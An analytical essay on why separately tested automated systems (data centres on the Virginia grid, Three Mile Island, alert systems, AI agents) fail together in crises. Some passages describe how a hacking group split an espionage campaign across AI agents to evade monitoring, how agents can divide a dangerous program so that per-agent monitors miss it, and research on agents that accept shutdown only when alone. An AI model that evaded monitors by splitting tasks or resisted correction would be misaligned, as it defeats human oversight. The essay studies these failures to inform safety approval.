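# When separately tested automated systems fail together in a crisis

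## The problem and the terms it needs

Automated systems trade shares, direct air defences, protect power lines and, more recently, write and run software on their own. Their makers and regulators mostly test them one at a time, each against its own safety rules. In use, the systems affect one another, and several that passed their separate tests can fail together, sometimes while each still follows its rules. The risk is highest in a crisis, when events move faster than the people in charge can respond. Anyone approving such systems for use in a crisis therefore has to judge whether they are safe together, which the separate tests don't show.

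### One faulty line and sixty load points

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to earth, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and left a permanent short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid, reconstructs the next 82 seconds in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the zone of the utility Dominion, and Henry's *Large Load Risk* places it in Northern Virginia.

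The line's protection cut off the short circuit in 42 milliseconds. An automatic control then reconnected the line, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves, but this one did not. The control made three attempts at each end of the line, the first at both ends together and the rest staggered, so there were six short circuits in all, including the original fault. Each one lowered the nearby voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal, and the protection cleared the fault correctly each time.

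Data centres guard against such dips with batteries or flywheels, which take over at once and power the computers until the grid recovers or a backup generator starts. After a single dip, a site with batteries normally returns to the grid almost immediately. But many sites also count dips, and after a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand. On 10 July the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, and utility equipment disconnected none of it.

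*Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), counts about 60 "individual data center load points" at 25 to 30 substations. A load point need not be a whole data centre, so the number of sites may be smaller. Each point lost between 2 and 85 megawatts, which on its own would barely affect a large grid. Together, the losses left more generation than demand, and the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage climbed to 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. NERC judged that neither rise endangered the grid on this occasion. It was concerned about the size of the combined loss, because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but had no comparable plans for many customers disconnecting at once.

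### Whose design worked?

Apart from the arrester, no component seems to have been faulty. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but was giving his own views, argues that no individual setting was wrong. A cautious setting is sensible because a needless switch to batteries does a site almost no harm, while a crashed rack of servers does a great deal. He blames a lack of coordination. Protection engineers normally grade their devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait, but nobody had graded the counting schemes in the data centres against the reconnection sequence on the line.

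The grid operator takes a harsher view. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said of a later, similar event that the data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the settings kept the computers running, as the owner wanted, but were poor by the standard of what the grid needs from a large customer. "Worked as designed" describes only the design of those settings, since no one had designed the system as a whole.

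The later event shows that the diagnosis achieved little by itself. NERC published its review in January 2025, and in February data centres in the same zone dropped another 1,500 megawatts or so. Then, on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line, and about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has seen. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion. The line's protection again worked as designed. The loss of a first block of 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the network's voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused sites using a further 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The two blocks add up to slightly more than the net fall in demand, perhaps because the figures are preliminary.

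Binding rules have come slowly. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid in the United States, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing loads by the end of the year. The first phase would set no minimum for ride-through, which means staying connected through a disturbance, and NERC expected to add one in 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's filings included ride-through provisions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. By then, more than two years had passed since the first event, and the sites and the line controls had kept running together.

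### Terms

A safety constraint is a rule meant to keep a system out of a harmful state. Examples include a trading limit and a rule that automatically disconnects a data centre after three voltage dips.

A combination is two or more automated systems, with their operators, that affect one another while running. The term covers systems that somebody assembled on purpose as well as those that merely share a grid or a market. In Virginia, the combination included the controls on the line, the protection at every load point and the control room staff. It had no single owner, as is common.

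A property is compositional if the whole must have it whenever every part does. Being free of lead is compositional, because a machine contains no lead if none of its parts do. Being light is not, since enough light parts make a heavy machine. Software engineers have known for decades that safety is not compositional either, but the practice of approving systems one by one assumes that it is. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces the engineers' insight to work on feature interaction, in which program features that behave correctly alone become incompatible when they run together.

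Two recent preprints describe this failure mathematically. In the example in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), reaching a forbidden capability *c* requires capabilities *a* and *b*. One agent has only *a* and another has only *b*, so each passes a test for whether it can reach *c*, but together they can reach it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) rules out a list that an approver might well want, in which any two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Suppose A1 and B1 hold matching halves of one secret key, A2 and B2 hold matching halves of another, and harm follows only when matching halves are combined. A1 and B2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. A2 and B1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. But then A1 and B1 are both on the list, even though they are unsafe together.

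*Safety is Non-Compositional* seems to go too far in concluding that approving components individually gives no formal guarantee for the system, however carefully they are designed. An approver could prevent the harm by refusing every agent that holds *a*, or every agent that holds half a key, but this would also rule out many harmless pairings. The proofs do show that no test of single agents can both prevent the harm and allow every harmless pairing. A stricter test helps only if the approver already knows which pieces are dangerous in combination.

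An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, step by step, towards a goal. It sends the order, files the change or runs the program itself. A decision aid is software that sorts information or recommends action while a person keeps the formal decision, so it affects the world only through that person. Decision aids still belong in the combination because the definition includes operators, and ten traders who follow similar recommendations can move a market just as ten programs can.

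Something close to the three-capability example has already happened with AI agents. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude for an espionage campaign. The group split the work into subtasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate agents, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign as a whole. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson takes the case as evidence that safety properties often don't carry over from single agents to groups. He also finds that the safety reports AI companies publish with their models include very few tests of agents working together.

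*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls the pattern of interaction the primary determinant of safety in groups of language models. In these groups, the order in which the models contribute can change the result, and an early judgement can spread whether or not it is correct. The Virginia case suggests that the parts matter too. If the sites had not used counting schemes, most of the lasting loss would probably not have occurred, even with the same wiring. But one has to know how the parts are connected to see which of their features are dangerous.

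### What a crisis changes

A combination of systems can run for years without trouble and still be unfit for a crisis. The most obvious difference in a crisis is that operators have less time to act. On 10 July 2024, most of the load was lost within 16 seconds of the first fault. The operators dealt with the consequences but had no realistic chance to prevent the loss.

The inputs are also rare. Three deep dips within a minute are familiar to an engineer who sets up line reconnection, but a data centre may go a long time without them, and a grid planner had little reason to study how sixty load points would respond. A long record without trouble therefore shows how the systems behave in quiet conditions, not how they would behave during such a sequence.

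Finally, many systems leave their normal mode together. On an ordinary day, a site switches to its generators because of a local problem, and the other sites carry on as usual. When every site detects the same fault, systems that had hardly influenced one another act in the same second, in modes that their owners may have tested only one system at a time or only on paper. Separate tests are least informative in this situation because they hold everything around the system steady.

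### How sound parts make an unsafe whole

There are four main ways in which this happens, and a single event can involve several of them.

- A neighbour breaks an assumption: one system's safety constraint relies on some fact about its surroundings, and another system makes that fact untrue.
- Two safeguards give conflicting commands, so that obeying one means defeating the other.
- Actions feed back: a protective step by one system worsens the conditions to which the others react, and their reactions worsen them again.
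- Safeguards share a cause of failure, such as a common design, supplier or trigger, and so fail at the same time.

The counting schemes relied on an assumption, probably never written down, that three dips in a minute mean the grid is in serious trouble, but the reconnection control produced three dips from one broken line. The schemes also had a common cause of failure. The industry had copied its reference designs from campus to campus, as Savalia points out in POWER Magazine, and sites with the same design tripped together. Feedback appeared in 2026, when the first block of load disconnected, which raised the voltage and caused more load to disconnect. Conflicting commands are harder to find in these events. The closest example is that one control kept trying to restore the line while another was taking customers off the grid, and neither had any information about the other.

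The right remedy depends on which of these is at work, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, identical settings at every site would remove some conflicts between safeguards but make it more likely that all the sites trip at once.

### The decision

The approver must decide whether a particular combination may run in a fast crisis. They can approve it, reject it, or approve it within stated limits, and the decision holds only for the systems, settings and operators they examined. A new member or a changed threshold makes a new combination. Waiting can amount to approval, as in Virginia, where the data centres and the line controls ran together after 2024 because nobody was responsible for deciding whether they should.

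The approver first judges whether the combined systems are prone to the interacting failures that the sociologist Charles Perrow described. If they are, the approver works out what each system's test proves and which assumptions about the system's surroundings that proof depends on. Engineers call a guarantee together with its assumptions a contract. The approver then maps how the systems affect one another, because an assumption can't be checked without knowing which other systems could break it. With this map, the approver can look for feedback loops and estimate the chance that safeguards fail together.

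The systems should be tested in combination only after these steps, because there are too many possible combinations to test them all and the earlier steps show which ones matter. The results guide the choice of limits and stops, which must not defeat each other either. The last step, which is no less important, is to establish whether the people involved will have the time and information to intervene. The approver must not count on them where they will not. The same steps apply to AI decision aids in financial markets and military crises, but they are harder to carry out there because the person who formally decides may be relying on the systems whose joint behaviour is in doubt.

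## Judging whether a combination is prone to interaction accidents

Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for the presidential commission that investigated it, and later set out a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run them, because of the way their parts interact. An approver can apply this theory to a new combination, which has no accident record, because the theory requires only a description of the combination.

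### Two kinds of accident

In a component-failure accident, a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, causing harm in a way that people can understand and could usually have prevented. In a system accident, several failures, perhaps all small, interact in a way nobody expected and get past the safeguards. Perrow called system accidents normal because the possibility is built into the system. They are still rare, as he says in his summary of the theory, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), and component failures cause far more accidents.

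Perrow thought two properties together make a system prone to interaction accidents. The first is interactive complexity. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can cause a puzzling reading in another. On an assembly line, which he calls linear, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. His signs of complexity include shared components, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, instruments that measure indirectly, and a process that its operators only partly understand.

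The other property is tight coupling. Its signs are that operators can't delay a step, change the order of steps or use another method, and that the only buffers are those the designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise with whatever is at hand.

Perrow crossed the two properties in a chart. These are some of his placings:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
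|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

A failing dam may be impossible to save, but the engineers can see what is wrong. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Perrow was most worried about systems in the top right-hand corner of his chart, where failures combine in confusing ways and spread before anyone has understood them.

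### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island's Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, heated water that circulated under pressure. In steam generators, this water boiled a separate supply, the feedwater, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser controlled the pressure in the reactor's circuit.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island stopped. The probable cause, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, was water leaking into the air system that controlled some filter valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before.

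A week later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, gave a preliminary timeline in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Within six seconds the pressure had risen enough to open a relief valve. The reactor then shut down automatically and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed by about the 15-second mark, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The control room indicator showed the valve as closed because it registered only the command sent to the valve.

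Within 30 seconds, three backup feedwater pumps were running, but they delivered no water because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. Eight minutes passed before the operators opened the valves, and meanwhile the steam generators were boiling dry.

At two minutes, low pressure automatically started an emergency injection of water into the reactor circuit. The operators stopped one injection pump at about four and a half minutes and a second at about ten and a half. They had no gauge for the water level over the core, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that they assumed the core was covered as long as the level in the pressuriser was high enough. That level was rising, but water elsewhere in the circuit was turning to steam. The operators also feared filling the pressuriser completely, which can damage the plant.

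Between 75 and 100 minutes into the accident, the operators switched off the vibrating main coolant pumps to prevent damage to them. The core began to overheat soon afterwards. Nobody shut off the leak until about 2.3 hours into the accident. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits a newcomer to the control room with the insight that saved the rest. The NRC found no detectable health effects from the small radioactive releases.

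Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, apparently the valve indicator. The staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident* blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, but also found that badly trained operators had made a minor incident much worse. Perrow replied in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the operators had to decide about the coolant injection before they could know which choice was wrong. After the accident, the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, told plants to keep the injection running. Within months that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer moved back towards its old one.

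The Three Mile Island accident may have been preventable. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the injection in the same way after the same type of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity and suffered no core damage. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, then proposed warning every plant with this equipment, but the warning went out only after Three Mile Island. Perrow argues that warnings stand out only in hindsight, since the NRC received about 2,000 event reports a year. His argument is only partly convincing, because the manufacturer's engineers had picked out the right event and the right lesson before the accident.

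Perrow's later wording makes Three Mile Island harder to classify as a normal accident. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he reserves the term for accidents in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but in 2001 he had written that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also questions the classification in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). The case still shows how small failures can combine and mislead trained people, but it is weak evidence that such accidents are inevitable.

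### Why more safeguards can mean more accidents

Every safety device is also a part that can fail and that affects other parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example that Perrow also used. The builders of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan installed zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966, a piece of it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Three Mile Island, the staff avoided a backup cooling route because they thought it would leak radioactive material.

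The political scientist Scott Sagan developed this into a case against redundancy, the use of duplicate parts or people so that one can take over if another fails. He argues in *The Limits of Safety* that duplicates make a system more complex, and that in complex organisations they often create hidden ways for several devices to fail together. People may also check less carefully when they know someone else will check too. Managers who feel well protected may run the system faster, which uses up the safety margin the duplicates were meant to add.

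Perrow and Sagan are right that a safeguard can't be assumed to make a system safer, but some safety improvements don't add complexity. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. It argues that duplicates help against random failures of single parts in loosely coupled systems, but not against errors in the design as a whole. An approver who finds two systems interfering with each other should therefore ask whether they need to be connected before asking for a monitor on the connection.

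### Who should have control?

Perrow saw a dilemma in running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast, responses must follow a fixed sequence, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complex systems also need local discretion, because the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. He doubted that an organisation could do both, and saw no clear solution except an expensive redesign.

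An aircraft carrier seems to combine local discretion with a strict chain of command, since even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. But Leveson and colleagues note that sailors can use this authority only to move to a state that is almost always safe, because a carrier usually has little other traffic around it. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may meet another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local discretion works best where each part can retreat to a safe state without endangering the others. The Virginia data centres had no such state, because switching to batteries protected the computers but disturbed the grid.

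### Can a good organisation escape?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues developed high-reliability theory by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. The researchers attributed these good records to habits such as constant attention to small failures, a willingness to let experienced front-line staff decide, and learning from near misses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds the use of simulation to imagine failures before they happen. The researchers regarded redundancy as a source of safety, the opposite of Perrow's view.

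These habits are worth having, but the research doesn't show that they are enough. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether others with the same habits had failed. The systems were also easier to run than they looked. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they have time to correct a mistake in one place. That makes the system loosely coupled, and the controllers' success fits Perrow's theory quite well. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini themselves described organisations with nearly full technical knowledge and stable processes. They also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without much loss. An approver preparing for a crisis can't assume that any of these conditions will hold.

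Sagan used formerly classified archives to reconstruct accidents and near misses, including false alarms, involving American nuclear weapons, and asked which of the two theories explained them better. He concluded that Perrow's did, even though the case seemed to favour high-reliability theory because few organisations have stronger reasons to be careful. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents because they were protecting their own interests. Sagan's work added an organisational reason for accidents to Perrow's technical ones.

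His evidence is strong on how safeguards and learning break down, but much weaker on how often disaster should follow. Leveson and colleagues observed in 2009 that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and that the same near misses could show either luck or a robust system. The lesson that carries over best is that if the owners of a combination have reasons to play down near misses, a clean report from them is weaker evidence than it seems, and the approver should ask for the raw incident logs.

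### Measuring complexity and coupling

Perrow never gave a scale for either property. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the concepts are ill-defined, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that it has little relevance to policy. Perrow partly conceded the point about scope, writing that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not truly system accidents because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

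Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow classified whole industries when he should have looked at designs. He put space missions among the tightly coupled systems, although spacecraft designers favour loosely coupled designs. He also admitted that he might have placed some systems on his chart according to how often they had accidents, in which case the chart could not explain those accidents. His own account of Three Mile Island shows that coupling can differ greatly between designs within one industry. An engineer can state the difference in minutes in this case, because the steam generators in the Babcock and Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, while Perrow gives 15 or 30 minutes for designs by other firms.

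Another objection is that no evidence could refute the theory. Someone who believes an accident is inevitable can always say it hasn't happened yet, and *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies this as an assumption built into Perrow's view. The objection succeeds against the claim that an accident is inevitable if the claim gives no date. It is weaker against the prediction that, among similar plants, the more complex and tightly coupled ones will have more trouble.

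Frederick Wolf tested a version of that comparison on oil refineries. He noted in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that very few people had tested the theory since 1984. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he examined 70 American refineries over 1993–1997. He treated the availability of resources as a factor in coupling, because an organisation with spare resources has more slack, and found a statistically significant relationship between resource availability and reliability (p = .01).

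The title overstates the finding. A p-value of .01 means chance alone would rarely produce so strong a relationship, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Refineries with more resources may also have better equipment and maintenance. A reliable plant isn't necessarily safe, since it can run without interruption while poisoning its neighbours. Wolf's study shows that researchers can quantify parts of the theory, but it gives no threshold above which an approver should refuse a combination of trading programs or AI agents.

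### Questions for an assessor

The theory works better as a screening tool than as a forecast. An assessor can put these questions to a particular combination, under the conditions expected in a crisis:

1. What is the worst harm the combination could cause?
2. Which components, data, suppliers or software do its members share?
3. Can the effects of one member's action come back to it through the others?
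4. Do the operators see the actual state of the system, or only a command, an estimate or a summary?
5. How long would it take to get from the first failure to harm that nobody can undo, and how long would a person need to understand what was happening?
6. Can the operators delay a step, change the order or use a substitute?
7. Can each member retreat to a safe state without endangering the others?
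8. Who can see the whole combination, and could they act in time?

The first question is about harm because complexity alone doesn't make a system dangerous. Questions 2 to 4 cover complexity, 5 and 6 cover coupling, and the last two cover control. The answers should come from designs, timings and drills, because classifying a combination by its past accidents would repeat Perrow's circularity. If a combination is both complex and tightly coupled, and the possible harm is catastrophic, Perrow would abandon it, scale it back sharply or redesign it. Redesign is the more useful starting point, since an approver can often ask for a delay or a separation that reduces coupling or complexity enough that the combination no longer has both problems.

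**A stock market.** Perrow named global financial markets as a possible recent addition to his list of risky systems. Trading programs react to the same prices and change them by trading, and these shared inputs and feedback make the market complex in most conditions. The market is also tightly coupled whenever trading continues at machine speed, because programs can trade far faster than a person can follow. An exchange can halt trading, which gives people time that the operators of a reactor don't have. But a halt doesn't remove the weakness that question 7 covers, which is that a firm that stops trading to protect itself may also take away the buyers on whom other firms depend.

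In an air-defence network, information is often indirect, because a radar track doesn't by itself establish who is flying an aircraft. Coupling depends on the threat, because a crew facing incoming missiles may not have time for the second check that might be possible with one unidentified aircraft in peacetime. Holding fire protects friendly aircraft but may leave a city exposed, so no single fallback is safe in every case.

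Disasters can also happen without time pressure. Scott Snook studied a case in which two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. Summarising the study, Perrow attributes the accident to many small mistakes combined with mismatches between organisations, and notes that it was one failure in more than 1,000 sorties. An approver should therefore treat such a network as complex even in quiet conditions, and as both complex and tightly coupled under attack.

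**A group of AI agents.** Agents built on the same model share a component, so they could all have the same blind spot. They often work from one another's messages, which may be incomplete or wrong, and their developers can't fully predict what they will do. These features make most such groups complex. How tightly they are coupled depends largely on the tools and permissions people give them, so the assessor has to judge the group together with its tools. A group that drafts documents for someone to review the next day belongs near the universities on Perrow's chart, but the same group belongs near the nuclear plants if it can move money or change a power plant's settings without waiting for review.

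Many people feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 date change would fail together. Failures did occur, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people, himself included, had thought. Agents that carry information and commands between previously separate services could remove some of the protection that this looser coupling gave, even if the services themselves don't change, which is a reason to look closely at what the agents connect.

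## Working out what a test of one system proves

Systems may have good test records even when their combination looks prone to interaction accidents, so the approver has to decide how much to rely on those records.

Saying that a system "passed" a test means that it keeps a certain safety constraint if its surroundings behave in a certain way. For example, a Virginia data centre might have passed a test showing that it stays connected if the grid produces at most two voltage dips in a minute. That result would still have been true on 10 July 2024, when a third dip came and the sites disconnected from the grid. Because a test result applies only when its condition is met, a system can help cause a disaster without contradicting its test.

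The statement can be written as a contract, with an assumption, *E*, about the system's environment and a guarantee, *G*, about what the system does there. *E* may be false in use, or the testers may have tried only a few of the cases it covers. A site that stayed connected through two dips ten seconds apart might disconnect if the dips were one second apart, or if its batteries were half empty. A proof, or a trial of every possible input, removes the risk from untested cases, but *E* may still be false in use.

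### The assume-guarantee rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for joining contracts. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least 1983, when Cliff Jones published a paper on programs that interfere with one another. For two systems, M1 and M2, the basic rule is:

> If ⟨*E*⟩ M1 ⟨*G*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨*E*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨*G*⟩.

Each system's assumption is in the brackets on its left, and its guarantee is in the brackets on its right. "True" means no assumption, and M1 ∥ M2 means the two systems running together. If M1 guarantees *G* whenever *E* holds, and M2 guarantees *E* whatever happens, then the pair guarantees *G*.

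Suppose the utility in Virginia had set its line control to try reconnecting only once, at both ends of the line together. A permanent fault would then cause two dips, one from the fault itself and one from the reconnection attempt. With M1 as the data centre and M2 as the line control, the rule implies that the site stays connected. But M2 has to include everything that can cause a dip at the site. If a storm hits two lines within a minute, each line control can keep to its limit of two dips and the site can still get four.

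An approver can therefore check each assumption in a test report to see which system guarantees that it holds. If none does, the approver can't rely on the test result when the systems run together.

### Two systems on an alert scale

Imagine two rival states that each use an automated system to set their forces' alert level, from 0 (calm) to 5 (ready to strike). System A copies B's level. System B sets its level one above A's, up to the maximum of 5. Both states want to keep the levels at 3 or below.

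Each state tests its own system against a simulated rival fixed at level 1. A stays at 1 and B stops at 2, so both pass comfortably. Then the two systems run together from level 1, taking turns, with B moving first:

| Move | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's level** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **B's level** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

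Neither system malfunctions. A's rule requires equal levels and B's requires a gap of one, so no pair of levels below the top of the scale satisfies both.

Checking the full contracts would have revealed the problem without a joint run. A's contract is that if B never goes above some level *k*, neither does A, provided A starts no higher than *k*. B's is that if A never goes above *k*, B never goes above *k* + 1. Proving that A stays at 3 or below requires B to stay at 3 or below, which requires A to stay at 2 or below. This requires B to stay at 2 or below, which requires A to stay at 1 or below, and so on. The last requirement is that A stay at 0, which is false from the start.

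The tests missed this because they covered only *k* = 1. Each system here has a single input with six possible values, so six trials of each system would have given the complete contracts. Nobody can test a language model that thoroughly, since its input can be almost any text.

### When each guarantee depends on the other

If we change B to copy A, just as A copies B, each system stays at 3 or below as long as the other does. Each contract's guarantee is now the other's assumption, but the contracts still allow both systems to be at 5, because then neither condition holds and neither guarantee applies. In symbols, "*E* implies *G*" and "*G* implies *E*" are both true when *E* and *G* are both false. The basic rule avoids this problem by requiring one guarantee that has no assumption.

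Circular contracts can still support a proof by induction, which goes step by step. Suppose both systems start at 3 or below and each reacts only to the other's last move. A's first move is safe because B's starting level was safe, B's next move is safe because A's was, and the same argument covers every later move. The induction fails for the original pair because B's guarantee is always one level looser than the level it starts from.

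Even for the two copiers, the induction holds only if both start at a safe level and neither makes an error afterwards. If a false alarm briefly puts one of them at 5, the other copies it and both stay at 5. Whether such a disturbance grows, persists or fades depends on the loop gain, the factor by which it changes on each trip round the loop. Both conditions are harder to meet in a crisis, because the levels may already be high when the systems begin to interact, and sensors may be receiving signals that nobody has seen before.

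Induction also does not support a guarantee that something will happen eventually. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, describe an AI agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which delegates it back. Each agent might have passed a test showing that it answers once the other has answered. Together they can still hand the task back and forth forever without either breaking its guarantee. A deadline such as "answer or report failure within one minute" solves this if it applies whatever the other agent does.

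### A cap that holds whatever the rival does

If B in the original pair is capped at 3, it still stays one above A but never goes above 3, whatever A does. B's guarantee no longer depends on A, so the basic rule applies. A never goes above B's highest level, so both stay at 3 or below. When they run together from 1, they reach 3 after four moves and stop. The cap also helps after an error. If a false alarm sends A to 5, B goes no higher than 3, and A comes back down when it copies B on its next move.

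The exact wording of the cap matters. A military planner might prefer to add an exception, so that B stays at 3 or below unless A goes above 3. The two versions behave identically in any test where the rival stays at 3 or below. But with the exception, a false alarm that sends A to 5 also sends B to 5, and both stay there. A tester can tell the versions apart only by simulating the behaviour the designers hoped to avoid, a rival at 4 or 5.

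Capping either system is enough for this pair. If A never goes above 2, B never goes above 3. But a capped system can't match a rival that has really gone to 4, and its owner may have bought an automatic system for that purpose. Each state would also prefer the other to accept the cap, and may be unable to confirm that it has. An approver who controls only one system should therefore look for a cap on that one.

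### Results from computer security

Security researchers ran into the same problem in the 1980s with noninterference, a property on which the rules for keeping classified information separate on military computers are based. SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference* defines one part of a system as noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what is later visible to the second.

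In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether such properties survive when engineers connect secure systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) explain that noninterference does not always survive. They also proved McCullough's conjecture that it survives if the connection has no feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. Similarly, in the alert example, A's copying would be harmless if B ignored A and followed a fixed schedule with a maximum of 3.

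Noninterference is harder to reason about than an alert limit because nobody can check it from a record of one run. You can tell from a log whether the level went above 3, but to show that a secret had no influence, you have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the secret had been different. The general theories of composition deal with properties of single runs, so security researchers had to develop their own theories.

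McCullough's solution, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), was a stricter property called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. A system built by connecting restrictive components is also restrictive. But the property rules out some components that satisfy noninterference, including some that would have been harmless where their owners meant to use them.

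### Results about AI agents

The two preprints on AI agents described earlier, with the forbidden capability and the matching keys, are newer versions of this finding. *Safety is Non-Compositional* adds that its three-capability example, in which the forbidden capability needs both of the others, is the smallest possible. If every capability depended on just one other, combining two safe agents could never make a forbidden capability reachable.

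In the preprint, Cosimo Spera acknowledges that the underlying phenomenon was already known in logic programming and in models of concurrent processes. Security specialists have also studied for decades how an attacker can combine separate permissions. Spera presents the formal treatment of AI agents as the new contribution. Independent checking would be particularly useful because Spera is the sole author, works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods.

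Some of the preprint's other theorems are mistaken. According to one, adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, but in the preprint's own example, two harmless capabilities each add one capability when introduced alone and add three when introduced together. Another theorem concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are groups of capabilities that lead to a forbidden one but stop doing so if any member is removed. According to this theorem, recognising such a set belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method. But the preprint's own fast algorithm can recognise one by checking the whole set, then rechecking it with each member left out in turn. These mistakes don't affect the three-capability example, which anyone can verify by hand.

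*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* gives a second kind of counterexample, which depends on a message. One agent sends a number and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives that number, and otherwise does nothing. Both are safe by the preprint's definition, which considers each agent alone, but the pair is unsafe. Testing each agent alone misses the danger because the second agent never receives the number. If the testers had sent it every possible number, they would have found the danger without running the first agent.

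The preprint also proves that two agents can split any program into two parts, neither of which does the same thing as the whole. A monitor that watches only one agent will let that agent's part through, even if it could recognise the complete program perfectly. A monitor that sees both agents' records might catch the program, but agents that belong to different companies may not share a monitor.

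### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that an agent can have a reason to allow this if it is unsure what people want. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. Waiting is valuable because the person may know the action would be harmful.

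Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond extend the model to several agents in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026). They test a single agent by checking whether it would wait if all the others were switched off, much as the two states tested their alert systems against a rival that never moved.

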